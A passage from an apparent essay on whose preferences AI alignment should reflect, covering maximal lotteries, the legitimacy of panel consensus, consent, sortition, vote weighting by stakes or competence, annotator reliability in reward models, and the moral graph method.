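For a single prompt, the ideal result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, in which the chatbot picks among answers with fixed probabilities. For the 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle, the lottery selects P 27% of the time, Q 64% and R 9%. A reward model would have to rank one of the three first, but the lottery can produce any of them.

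This helps only when there is such a cycle. The panel has none, so Nash learning would produce A every time, as majority rule does. The 45 people who rank A last would do better under the ordinary reward model, which favours B. Nash learning prevents exact copies from affecting the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change it.

The theoretical case for Nash learning concerns everyone's average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues report how far each method can fall below the best possible average in the worst case. The shortfall depends on η, which measures how consistently raters choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the best achievable average can be about η/2 times the one that Nash learning delivers, and no other method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee better. For the ordinary reward model, the factor is at least about η. The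 average can be good even if the same minority loses on every prompt, so this result gives a developer no assurance about the panel's 45.

### Losses before the ratings

A view may also disappear before anyone compares two answers, if the developer builds its principles or candidate answers from a language model's summary of what people said. The summaries of 1,000 opinions discussed earlier had this weakness. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), among others, for the point that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented in such summaries and in the text models learn from. They favour using language models to condense thousands of contributions, which would otherwise take teams of trained facilitators, but consider it difficult to keep minority perspectives in proportion.

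None of the remedies above can correct this loss, because they all start from raters' choices between candidate answers. A developer could check for the problem by comparing the summary with a sample of the original contributions, or by asking contributors whether the summary reflects their views.

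## Does agreement within a subgroup bind everyone else?

A developer that keeps every minority view in its summaries and ratings has still heard only from the people it asked. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people, but its default on political persuasion applies to everyone who uses ChatGPT and also affects people who don't, such as voters who read an essay it wrote. Almost none of these people agreed to the default, so a developer that relies on a group's agreement needs to explain why that agreement should count for everyone else.

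The explanation will depend on who agreed. The panel of 100 could come to accept option B, the essay with a note on the other side, in three ways:

- The developer picks the members by lot from the public, and after a discussion all 100 accept B.
- The ten members of camp Z, who want the assistant to decline, walk out, and the remaining 90 accept B.
- The members all work for the developer, and the staff agree on B among themselves.

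In each case the developer could announce unanimous support for B.

### What it means to bind someone

Legitimacy, the right of a process to have its result accepted, is separate from the quality of the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a system's good behaviour doesn't show that anyone had the right to choose its objectives, and gives the example of social media platforms, which were useful but still provoked a political backlash. So B might be the best option and still not bind anyone. B might also bind people despite being a mistake, because a legitimate process can produce a bad result. *Position* (2026) supports democratic processes for choosing an AI system's values, but points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms.

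Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two kinds of power that a rule-maker might have over other people. Authority is the power to give people reasons to act, as a teacher does by setting homework. Coercive power is the power to stop people from doing what they want. An assistant that refuses to order meat obstructs its user without commanding them to become a vegetarian. Steingrüber and Baum think coercion is the more pressing worry, and that the coercer is whoever chose the rule, while the AI system is only the means.

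Whether the rule coerces anyone depends on what alternatives users have. A user who can easily buy the meat herself or ask a different assistant is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food, but she would be coerced if that assistant were the standard way to shop. By this reasoning, a small company's staff could adopt B without asking anyone, since users who dislike the note can use another assistant. The same rule would need much more justification if every major developer adopted it.

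However, being able to switch chatbots helps only the people who use them. A voter can't avoid a campaign's one-sided essays by changing her own chatbot, and if the campaign's chatbot refuses to write them, the campaign can switch to one that will. A wide choice of AI systems could therefore make things worse for people outside the conversation.

### Consent

Actual consent is the clearest reason a rule might bind someone, but it covers only the people who gave it. Staff may have agreed in their contracts to follow company policy. The ten people who walked out of the panel did not agree to B by leaving, unless they had promised to accept whatever the others decided.

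Continued use of a product counts as consent only if stopping is reasonably easy, which is also the condition that Steingrüber and Baum set for a rule not to be coercive. David Hume made a similar argument about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared a poor peasant, who is said to consent to a government by staying in the country, to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. A developer can't claim even this weak form of consent from people who never used the product.

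### Representation by lot

The randomly chosen panel has a better claim to speak for others. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends assemblies chosen by lot as a form of democratic representation. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, and nobody gets in through wealth or ambition. People who weren't picked can't complain that the process treated them as inferior, although they still have less say than those who were.

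Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that a panel stops resembling the public once its members learn and change their minds. Suppose the panel's members from camp Z came to accept B after hearing evidence about how people read political essays. People outside the panel who share their original view haven't heard that evidence. Lafont thinks asking them to accept the panel's conclusion anyway is asking for blind deference. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the evidence and the panel's reasons, but most people probably wouldn't read them.

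Chance also limits what a panel can represent. If 1% of the public would reject B even after the same discussion, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. For a service with 100 million users, 1% is a million people. A split vote is even less reliable evidence of public opinion. When 55 members of a random panel favour A, the true share could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so A may not have majority support outside the panel.

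Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations were even further from a lottery, since both recruited willing participants and then screened them. A lottery would also require the developer to decide which population to draw from.

### Everyone affected

A common answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin examined this "all-affected principle" in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group can't settle who belongs to it by voting, because it would first have to settle who may vote on that, and so on without end. The principle seems to stop this regress by supplying a membership rule that doesn't depend on a vote.

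But who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who takes part. If the panel adopts D, the main people affected are users who wanted an essay. If it adopts A, they include every voter who reads an essay. Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Since that is impractical, he considers alternatives, such as limiting a group's power to matters that affect only its members, or having it compensate outsiders it harms.

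Some theorists prefer a narrower principle that includes only the people the rules govern. For a chatbot, this might mean its users, which would leave out the voters. The developer therefore has to choose a principle of inclusion before inviting anyone, and that choice may determine the result.

Procedures raise the same problem as membership. Steingrüber and Baum note that any recognisably democratic process makes assumptions about values, such as that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject these assumptions, and a process can't justify its own starting point. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for constitutions that a country might write for a national AI model. They cite the political theorist Jon Elster's point that founders can't already have the authority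 that only a founding could create. They think designers can still go ahead, but ask them to be open about who they are and who gave them the task.

That seems a sensible response, because the regress affects every institution, including long-established democracies. The regress rules out the claim that any process is legitimate at every level, but a panel drawn by lot can still be better than a panel of the developer's employees.

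### What everyone could accept

Habermas proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion, even if some of them don't take part. Under this test, a subgroup's agreement doesn't bind everyone else by itself. To justify B, the 90 people who accept it would need reasons that the ten people who left could accept too.

Beltoft and colleagues adopt this standard for AI constitutions, and infer that developers should genuinely consider the opinions of representatives of everyone affected. That requirement is weaker than the standard, because a developer can listen carefully to a representative of camp Z and then adopt a rule that no member of camp Z could accept.

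A related approach, contractualism, looks for principles that people with different values would agree on under fair conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should align AI systems with such principles instead of combining everyone's preferences. Bringing all the parties together is rarely feasible, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes using limited time and computing power to approximate the agreement they would reach. This takes much less time and effort than a real negotiation, but it replaces agreement with a prediction of agreement. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the basic objection in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Imagining one may be a good way to work out what is fair, but then the rule's fairness has to justify it, since nobody agreed to anything.

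In the best-known imagined agreement, Rawls's, people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the idea to AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks that people behind the veil would probably want AI systems to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they would value human control and might insist that AI benefit the least well off.

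These principles don't settle the panel's question. Suppose, as before, that people get 3 points from their first choice and none from their last. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 members would expect 1.90 points from B, 1.80 from C and 1.65 from A, and would choose B. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would find B and C tied. Both would reject A, the majority's favourite. As Neuman notes, Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a person behind the veil who maximises expected benefit arrives at utilitarianism, not at Rawls's principles. The imagined agreement therefore depends on the attitude to risk we assume people have.

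### Overlapping consensus

Rawls also described a kind of agreement that might really exist, an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. One person may support a ban on torture because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because he thinks torture causes more harm than it prevents. Both endorse the ban, so neither imposes values on the other or needs the other to convert.

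Gabriel considers whether AI developers could rely on a consensus like this. He looks for one at the global level, partly because societies have different ideas of justice and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet. Human rights are his most promising candidate. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all offered justifications for them. But people agree most widely on negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, and these give an assistant little guidance. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give more guidance but have less support.

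Steingrüber and Baum make a similar point about democratic approaches in general. People who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which is too thin to regulate an AI system. Somebody must then add detail that not everyone has accepted. The panel might easily agree that the assistant should respect voters but disagree about whether the note counts as respect.

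Published ethics codes have the same weakness. A 2019 study by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which Gabriel discusses, compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant and whom they applied to. The largest share came from private companies, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". For such a consensus, the principles would need to come from a genuinely inclusive and intercultural process, give concrete guidance, and keep people's support after they had seen the results.

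The constitution that Anthropic's researchers derived from public input falls short of these conditions. All its contributors were American, it leaves conflicts between its principles unresolved, and participants might have reconsidered the "least scary" principle after seeing the refusal it probably caused.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that an overlap has real value only if it results from deep and inclusive discussion. One reason is that a principle's legitimacy depends on first recognising people's right to speak about it. The other is that nobody knows the whole truth, so a narrow discussion is more likely to miss part of it.

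In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on a paper he wrote with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that developers owe a justification to the people an AI system affects, and should align it with the principles that a fair process produces. Developers then don't need to find an existing consensus. But this raises the earlier questions again, because people may also disagree about who belongs in a fair process and what rules it should follow.

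### Expertise and the case against wider participation

The developer's staff could instead claim to know best. They may well know more than the public about how one-sided essays affect voters, but it is much harder for them to defend a claim to know which values an assistant should follow, because thoughtful people disagree about values and have no agreed way to prove one another wrong.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts may not need such a proof. They could use a decision rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. It multiplies an option's value under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is right, then adds the results. Suppose the staff think a permissive theory has a 60% chance of being right and a strict one has a 40% chance. Writing the essay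 is worth 5 under the permissive theory and −10 under the strict one, while declining is worth 0 under both. The expected value of writing the essay is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1, so under this rule the assistant should decline.

If the permissive theory had a 70% chance instead, the result would be 0.5 and the assistant should write the essay. Gabriel objects that people who use such methods would still have to persuade others who assign different probabilities. Even if the staff got the probabilities right, they would face the philosopher David Estlund's objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being correct doesn't make someone the boss. For example, a doctor may be right about the best treatment and still need the patient's permission.

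Other critics doubt that more participation would help. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. His five objections are that the demand for participation:

1. rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimation;
2. duplicates existing institutions of government;
3. uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own;
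4. is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks some problems and creates others;
5. is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

He would prefer to make the administrative and executive bodies that already govern AI more democratic.

The objection about duplication is convincing where a legislature can act. An elected parliament that regulates automated political persuasion already has a recognised claim to bind people who disagree, and a company's panel would add little to that claim. But no parliament is likely to decide whether a chatbot should append a note to an essay. If the public has no say in such details, the company alone decides them for users in every country where it operates. Steingrüber and Baum suggest a middle course that combines expert judgment, participation on selected questions, and safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

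### Agreement can be weak evidence

Even if a subgroup's agreement does not bind outsiders, it might still be evidence that they would agree too. How strong that evidence is depends on how the subgroup reached agreement.

When camp Z leaves, support for B rises from 90% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. A report that mentions only the final vote makes B look more widely acceptable than it is. The same distortion is harder to see when the people who dislike AI most never join the panel. *Position* raises this objection to ordinary training on human feedback, where "aggregate preference" means the preferences of whichever people the developer had the budget to sample.

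Discussion can also push a like-minded group further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern called group polarisation. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, reports an experiment in which residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups drawn from a single city. Most of the Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of a group agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their views anonymously. A company whose staff share an outlook could likewise become more united while moving further from the public. Organisers can counter this with mixed groups, balanced briefing material and trained moderators.

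Some people go along with a group although they privately disagree. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that Asch's participants conformed in 37% of trials. Asch also found that conformity fell sharply when one of the others gave the right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba observed a similar effect in an experiment with 348 people who received advice from AI systems on questions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People relied too much on the advice when the systems agreed, and felt less pressure to conform when one system dissented.

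These were factual questions, and the evidence from AI advisers is only indirectly relevant to a human panel. But if the same is true of disagreements about values, camp Z's departure removes ten votes, and anyone among the remaining 90 who had doubts about B also loses the only people willing to speak against it.

Groups often decide without voting. A chair proposes B, asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing and declares it adopted. The sociologist Philippe Urfalino, in *The Rule of Non-Opposition* (2014), calls this decision by apparent consensus and distinguishes it from a unanimous vote. A silent member may dislike the proposal but defer to colleagues who know more, or think that objecting isn't worth the trouble. This can be a good way for a committee to work, since its members have let the decision pass, but it gives outsiders little reason to think that every member approved.

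Beltoft and colleagues use a version of this rule. They would mark a provision of an AI constitution as "settled" when discussion converges and nobody raises a material objection. To keep silence from hiding a real dispute, they add the status "contested", which puts a minority's wording beside the main text and records who proposed it and why. They argue that the same body should write both versions, because otherwise the minority's will tend to be badly drafted. But the proposer must first show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and is shared by a constituency, so a lone dissenter's objection may still go unrecorded.

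In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), which is about scientific panels, John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that unanimity is the wrong thing to ask of a group. If the public trusts only unanimous experts, the experts have a reason to conceal their disagreements. Beatty and Moore think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion, which a persistent minority improves if the others can't easily dismiss it. Members can agree to let a position stand as the group's while reporting that some of them still disagree. By this standard, a report that 90 members accepted B and ten preferred D, with the ten's reasons, is a better basis for trust than a unanimous vote by the 90 who stayed.

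### People secretly left out

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), several of whom later helped build the Habermas Machine, measured what happens when a statement of agreement omits some of the group. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, they trained a language model to write consensus statements from the opinions of small groups in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The system worked much like the Habermas Machine, but it chose the draft with the highest predicted average agreement instead of using the Schulze rule.

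In the main evaluation, the groups had five members, but the researchers based some statements on only three or four members' opinions, without telling anyone. All five members then rated the statements. On a seven-point scale, members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on average than those whose opinions were included (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Ratings of the statements' quality did not differ significantly between the two.

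The participants didn't know that the model hadn't seen their opinions, so resentment can't explain the gap. They agreed less because the text fitted their opinions less well. People may therefore think a consensus statement is well written and still disagree with it, and a developer that asks only about quality will not notice. The gap is modest, though, at half a point. Someone whose opinion the model never saw may have shared most of it with another member, which would be less likely for a true outlier.

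In 41% of cases where a group was divided at the start, every member at least somewhat agreed with one or more of the system's statements. That is a good result for divided groups, but somewhat agreeing with a paragraph is much weaker than accepting a rule. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions the group never endorsed.

### What a subgroup can do without binding others

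International agreements are a model of consensus that doesn't bind outsiders. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The other countries' signatures did not commit either of them to anything. A treaty wouldn't have done so either, because under international law a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it.

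The Paris statement was not a treaty, so it committed the signatories only politically. But they could still act on it within their own borders, for example by regulating what American companies sell there. Each country's right to do so would come from its own legal authority, not from the number of signatures.

A developer can similarly take advice from a consultation without claiming that the results bind the public. Beltoft and colleagues borrow the distinction between consulting people and giving them power over the decision from Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969). They want organisers to state which of the two they are offering, though they don't consider consultation illegitimate. OpenAI was clear that the results of its grant programme were not binding. A developer that consults people and then announces that "the public decided" claims an authority that neither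 it nor the participants have.

Agreement within a subgroup can also be evidence of what others would accept, provided that the developer reports who took part, who left and what the objectors said. If panels in several countries, recruited in different ways, all accepted B, that would be a fairly good reason to expect that most people could live with it. The people who weren't asked would still need a way to challenge the result. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* describes public contestation as a backstop against excluding marginalised interests, and discusses how to build it into governance as AI companies invoke democratic values to gain legitimacy.

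A group can bind its own members. A political party could agree that its campaigners will use only essays that include a note on the opposing view, and a developer's staff could commit the company to publishing every change to its default. Neither agreement would bind outsiders, but a public promise would give them grounds to complain if the party or company broke it.

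## Should some people's views count for more?

A developer that has chosen whom to ask must also decide how much each answer counts. Equal votes are the usual choice, but modestly unequal weights can change the result. Suppose each of the ten members of camp Z, who want the assistant to decline, casts w votes, while everyone else on the panel of 100 casts one. In a vote between A and C, A gets 55 votes from camp X and C gets 35 + 10w, so A loses if w exceeds 2.

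| Votes per member of camp Z | Option that beats all the others |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | A: write it |
| Between 2 and 9 | C: both sides only |
| More than 9 | D: decline |

Option B, the compromise that the Borda count and the proportional veto core both select, doesn't win at any weight. Camp Z prefers C to B, so giving its members more votes hurts B as well as A.

Developers often give some people's views more weight without meaning to. Ordinary reward model training weights every comparison equally, so someone who judges 500 pairs of answers has ten times the influence of someone who judges 50. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checks for this by averaging each annotator's results first, so that prolific annotators don't dominate. The correction changed each category's average by less than one point there, but it could matter more where a few people do most of the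 rating.

Deliberately giving some people's views more weight requires a reason. The usual reasons are that these people have more to lose, know more, hold values that others recognise as wiser, or belong to a group that the sample under-represents.

### Stakes

Suppose the referendum decides whether a minority keeps its residence permits, and the members of camp Z belong to that minority. They could lose their homes partly because of a persuasive essay, while members of camp X have little to lose either way. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they think they are in a national election. They see the same principle in local government, where residents decide local questions, and in individual rights, which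 let a person decide alone when nobody else has a stake.

They argue against Christiano's case for equal votes. If a group owes everyone's interests equal consideration, they say, equal votes don't provide it when stakes differ, because many people with small stakes can outvote a few with large ones.

They also prove that if each voter's weight in a choice between two options equals the difference the choice makes to their interests, and people vote according to their interests, the weighted majority always favours the option that serves people's interests better in total. This still holds if the weights and the total are both adjusted so that a gain counts for more when the person is badly off. Because the vote ranks all the options by this total, majorities can't form a cycle like the one among the 23 voters.

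The points from the maximin example, 3 for a first choice down to 0 for a last, can serve as a measure of the panel members' interests. Between A and B, each member of camp X has 1 point at stake and votes for A, which gives A 55 points. Each member of camp Y has 2 points at stake and each member of camp Z has 1, and they vote for B, which wins with 80. B also beats C, by 55 to 45. But if the members of camp Z have more than twice as much at stake as this measure assigns them, C wins.

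Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an organiser who could measure stakes this precisely would still have reason to hold a vote, because stakes show the size of a person's interest but not its direction. An organiser may know that permit holders have a lot to lose without knowing which default they would choose.

Deciding who should measure people's stakes is harder. If people reported their own, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't give people extra power merely for feeling strongly. Someone else sets the weights before the vote, and after that nobody can gain by voting insincerely between two options. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would base the weights on a general theory of social justice. But people who disagree about what an assistant should do may well disagree about justice too, so whoever picks the theory has a large influence on the result.

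Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, also want to weight votes by how much a decision affects each person, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections and defend a different criterion. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that stakes can be uncertain, impossible to compare, or strategically reported. For example, an organiser may have no common scale for comparing a resident's fear of deportation with a campaigner's interest in free speech. In such cases, the paper suggests that it may be more honest to report affected groups separately than to combine them into one number.

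One way to limit exaggeration is to give everyone a fixed budget of voting credits. Under quadratic voting, a person spends n² credits to cast n votes on a question, so casting three votes takes nine credits. This gives people a reason to save credits for the questions that matter most to them. But because everyone gets the same budget, someone with a great deal at stake on every question has no more influence overall than someone with little at stake on any. The method also doesn't limit exaggeration when a panel has only one question, because nobody has a reason to save credits.

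Elections can roughly give more weight to people with more at stake, because indifferent people can stay at home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40% minority with high stakes, which can win if enough of an indifferent majority doesn't vote. A consultation that pays people to answer every question removes this effect.

Some developers might leave the measuring to a model. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) tested an AI judge that gives each stakeholder a weight and a satisfaction score for an answer, then adds up the weighted scores. The weights should depend only on the question, but they changed from one answer to the next. Suppose one answer satisfies users at 0.9 and voters at 0.3, while another satisfies both at 0.61. With equal weights, the second wins by 0.61 to 0.60. If the judge gives users a weight of 0.55 when it scores the first answer, that answer gets 0.63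 and wins. The paper found that fluctuations of this size could reverse the training signal when two answers had similar scores. Fixing the weights once for each question would prevent this and let outsiders see the weights.

Even with a formula for weighting groups, somebody has to rate each group's expertise and impact and decide how much each factor matters. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes weighting seven groups, including affected communities, technical experts and industry representatives, based partly on these two factors. It converts the groups' scores into weights with an exponential function, which magnifies differences. If six groups had equal scores and the seventh scored 2 points more, the seventh would get 55% of the total weight.

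### Competence

When a question has two possible answers and one is right, more accurate judges should count for more. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), if judges err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

The formula comes from multiplying the odds that each judge is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. A judge who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and five such judges who agree have combined odds of about 7.6 to 1. If all five disagree with the better judge, the odds that she is right are 9 to 7.6, or about 54%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives her a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, or 2.03 for all five.

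Together, these six people would be right 90% of the time with the best weights, but only 77% of the time with equal votes and a coin toss for ties. Someone who does no better than chance gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of her answer is right 70% of the time. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights and also examined judgments that are not independent, such as those of several people who rely on one report.

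The proof assumes that the group's members have "identical objectives" and differ only in their ability to identify the best way to achieve them. Camps X and Z don't meet this condition. The weights therefore suit a factual question, such as whether one-sided essays change votes, but not the choice between the panel's four options. For a factual question, a developer can estimate p by checking how often each expert has been right in the past.

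John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should get more votes. Estlund, who calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy", accepts that some people may know better than others what a government should do. He denies that this entitles them to rule, and argues that reasonable people would not all accept any particular list of the wise. Educated people might also share biases, connected with their class, race or sex, that do more harm than their knowledge does good, and testing their knowledge could not rule this out. A panel of AI researchers might likewise know the most about persuasion but share an unusual enthusiasm for AI.

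Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject competence weights too, partly because an official finding that someone has poor moral judgment would be humiliating. They would let experts influence the result by persuading others. A developer could follow this advice by publishing the evidence on political essays before a panel votes and then counting every vote equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make an exception for people who can't represent themselves, such as young children, and let trustees exercise whatever share of power those people can't exercise themselves. This matters for a chatbot that children use, although they doubt that parents should automatically be the trustees on political questions.

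### Reliable raters and unusual ones

Recent work on reward models has revived competence weights, usually under the name "reliability". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes studies that give each annotator a number, β, for reliability or expertise. Usually, β multiplies the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, an annotator with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. An annotator with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so the fitted model learns little from that person's choices.

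The review points out that annotators differ in values as well as in expertise, attention and consistency. A single number can't separate these. Suppose a careful member of camp Z keeps choosing answers that the rest of the panel scores low. A model that fits one set of scores to everybody will give her a low β, as though she were guessing. If β can be negative, the model will treat each of her choices as evidence for the other answer.

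*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also weights the comparisons, so that those on which reliable annotators agree affect training more than controversial ones. It measures disagreement by the binary entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, which is 0 when all the votes go one way and 1 when they divide equally. If all panel members were equally reliable, their 55–45 split between A and B would score 0.99, against 0.47 for their 90–10 preference for C over D. The model would learn mainly that it shouldn't decline, and very little about the question that divides the panel. This is sensible if the panel is split because some members were careless, but not if their values conflict.

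Comparing a person's answers with her own earlier ones is a fairer test of care than comparing them with other people's, because someone with unusual but consistent views would pass. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses annotators' inconsistency as a sign of whether a stated preference is valid, and examines how inconsistency varies between subjects and affects the combined result. However, a consistent person can still be wrong, and a thoughtful person may change her mind.

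The right weights also depend on what the developer wants from its annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the designers should choose people who would answer as the designers would, and can freely overrule them. If annotators supply evidence, experts should count for more on technical facts, but a survey of community opinion needs no experts. If annotators have authority to decide as representatives of the public, they must be a random or representative sample.

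Coyne observes that agreement between annotators is a poor measure of quality when they act as representatives, since a diverse public will disagree. He recommends splitting a task into parts and giving annotators whichever role suits each part. For the referendum essay, a developer could ask fact-checkers whether a draft contains false claims and ask a representative panel whether the assistant should write the essay.

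### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to give wiser values more influence without deciding in advance which people are wise. Their work was part of OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs. Participants compare values, not one another, and their judgments form a "moral graph", which records the values that people consider wiser than others in a given context. The process works like this:

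1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks each participant what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a contentious request, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to.
2. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", which the participant can edit. Software merges cards that express the same value.
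3. GPT-4 writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the character became wiser.
4. If a majority agrees that the character did, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one.
5. PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, ranks the values. An arrow raises the value it points to, and raises it more if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly.

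The last step lets judgments build on one another. If people consider A wiser than B, and others consider D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgments. An ordinary count of votes for D would ignore the judgment that A is wiser than B.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of the participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

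The researchers also looked for signs that people with relevant experience gained influence. They found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as participants added more arrows, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes. The PageRank result is attractive because nobody had given these participants extra votes. However, it concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

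The judgments of wisdom are also not fully independent, because participants read an argument for one side before saying whether they agreed. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a story in the opposite direction might have persuaded some of the same participants. The number of judgments is also small. 500 people judging three stories each make 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 per arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the stories and that more work is needed on how much a convincing story can sway people.

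One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should not have one. The chatbot asked about her own life, and she described how her faith had matured. Her value joined a religious branch of the graph, where the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as getting past a slogan to the value underneath, and they found no link between how ideological people's first answers were and how well they felt represented. But the winning value is compatible with having an abortion, which the participant had called murder. The graph contains few conflicts partly because the interview turns positions like hers into values that no longer state the objection.

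For comparison, the researchers ran two Polis consultations with 300 people each. Participants in the moral graph gave higher ratings on every question about legitimacy. The interview format might explain some of the difference, since a private interview could make people feel heard regardless of how the software used their answers.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so their results cover how people felt about the values, not how they felt about a chatbot's behaviour. They also accept that the method does not resolve cases where people are simply competing for power, and suggest separate models or a vote for these. A referendum campaign may be such a case.

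### Correcting a skewed sample

Unequal weights sometimes restore equal influence. Suppose camp Z consists of the panel's members over 65, and that people over 65 make up 20% of the public but only 10% of the panel. A survey researcher would weight each group by its share of the public divided by its share of the panel, which gives each older member a weight of 2 and everyone else 0.89. An older member then counts 2.25 times as much as a younger one, which is above the threshold of 2, so C replaces A as the winner.

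If people over 65 were only 10% of the public, the same ratio of 2.25 would give them more than an equal say. A developer might still justify that weighting by the group's stakes or past exclusion, but could no longer call it a correction.

Corrections have limits. If two members of a 100-person panel stand for a tenth of the public, each gets a weight of 5, and the result is only about as precise as one from 75 people with equal weights. Those two members' personal quirks also count five times. Weighting cannot represent a group with no members on the panel, such as the people whom Anthropic's screening questions removed. The organisers also have to know which traits matter. Some of the teams that OpenAI funded considered online samples too enthusiastic about AI, and matching the public by age and sex does not correct that.

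Equal influence can require unequal weights in an assembly of delegates too. If a country of 100 million and a country of one million each send one delegate, weights proportional to population give the larger country's delegate 100 times the weight. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, asked which weights would give every individual equal influence. If people's preferences are independent of one another, the weights should be proportional to the square root of population, a ratio of 10 to 1. But if opinion divides along national lines, weights proportional to population itself soon become fairer. An organiser of a global assembly on AI would therefore need to know how closely opinion follows nationality before choosing weights that give people equal influence.

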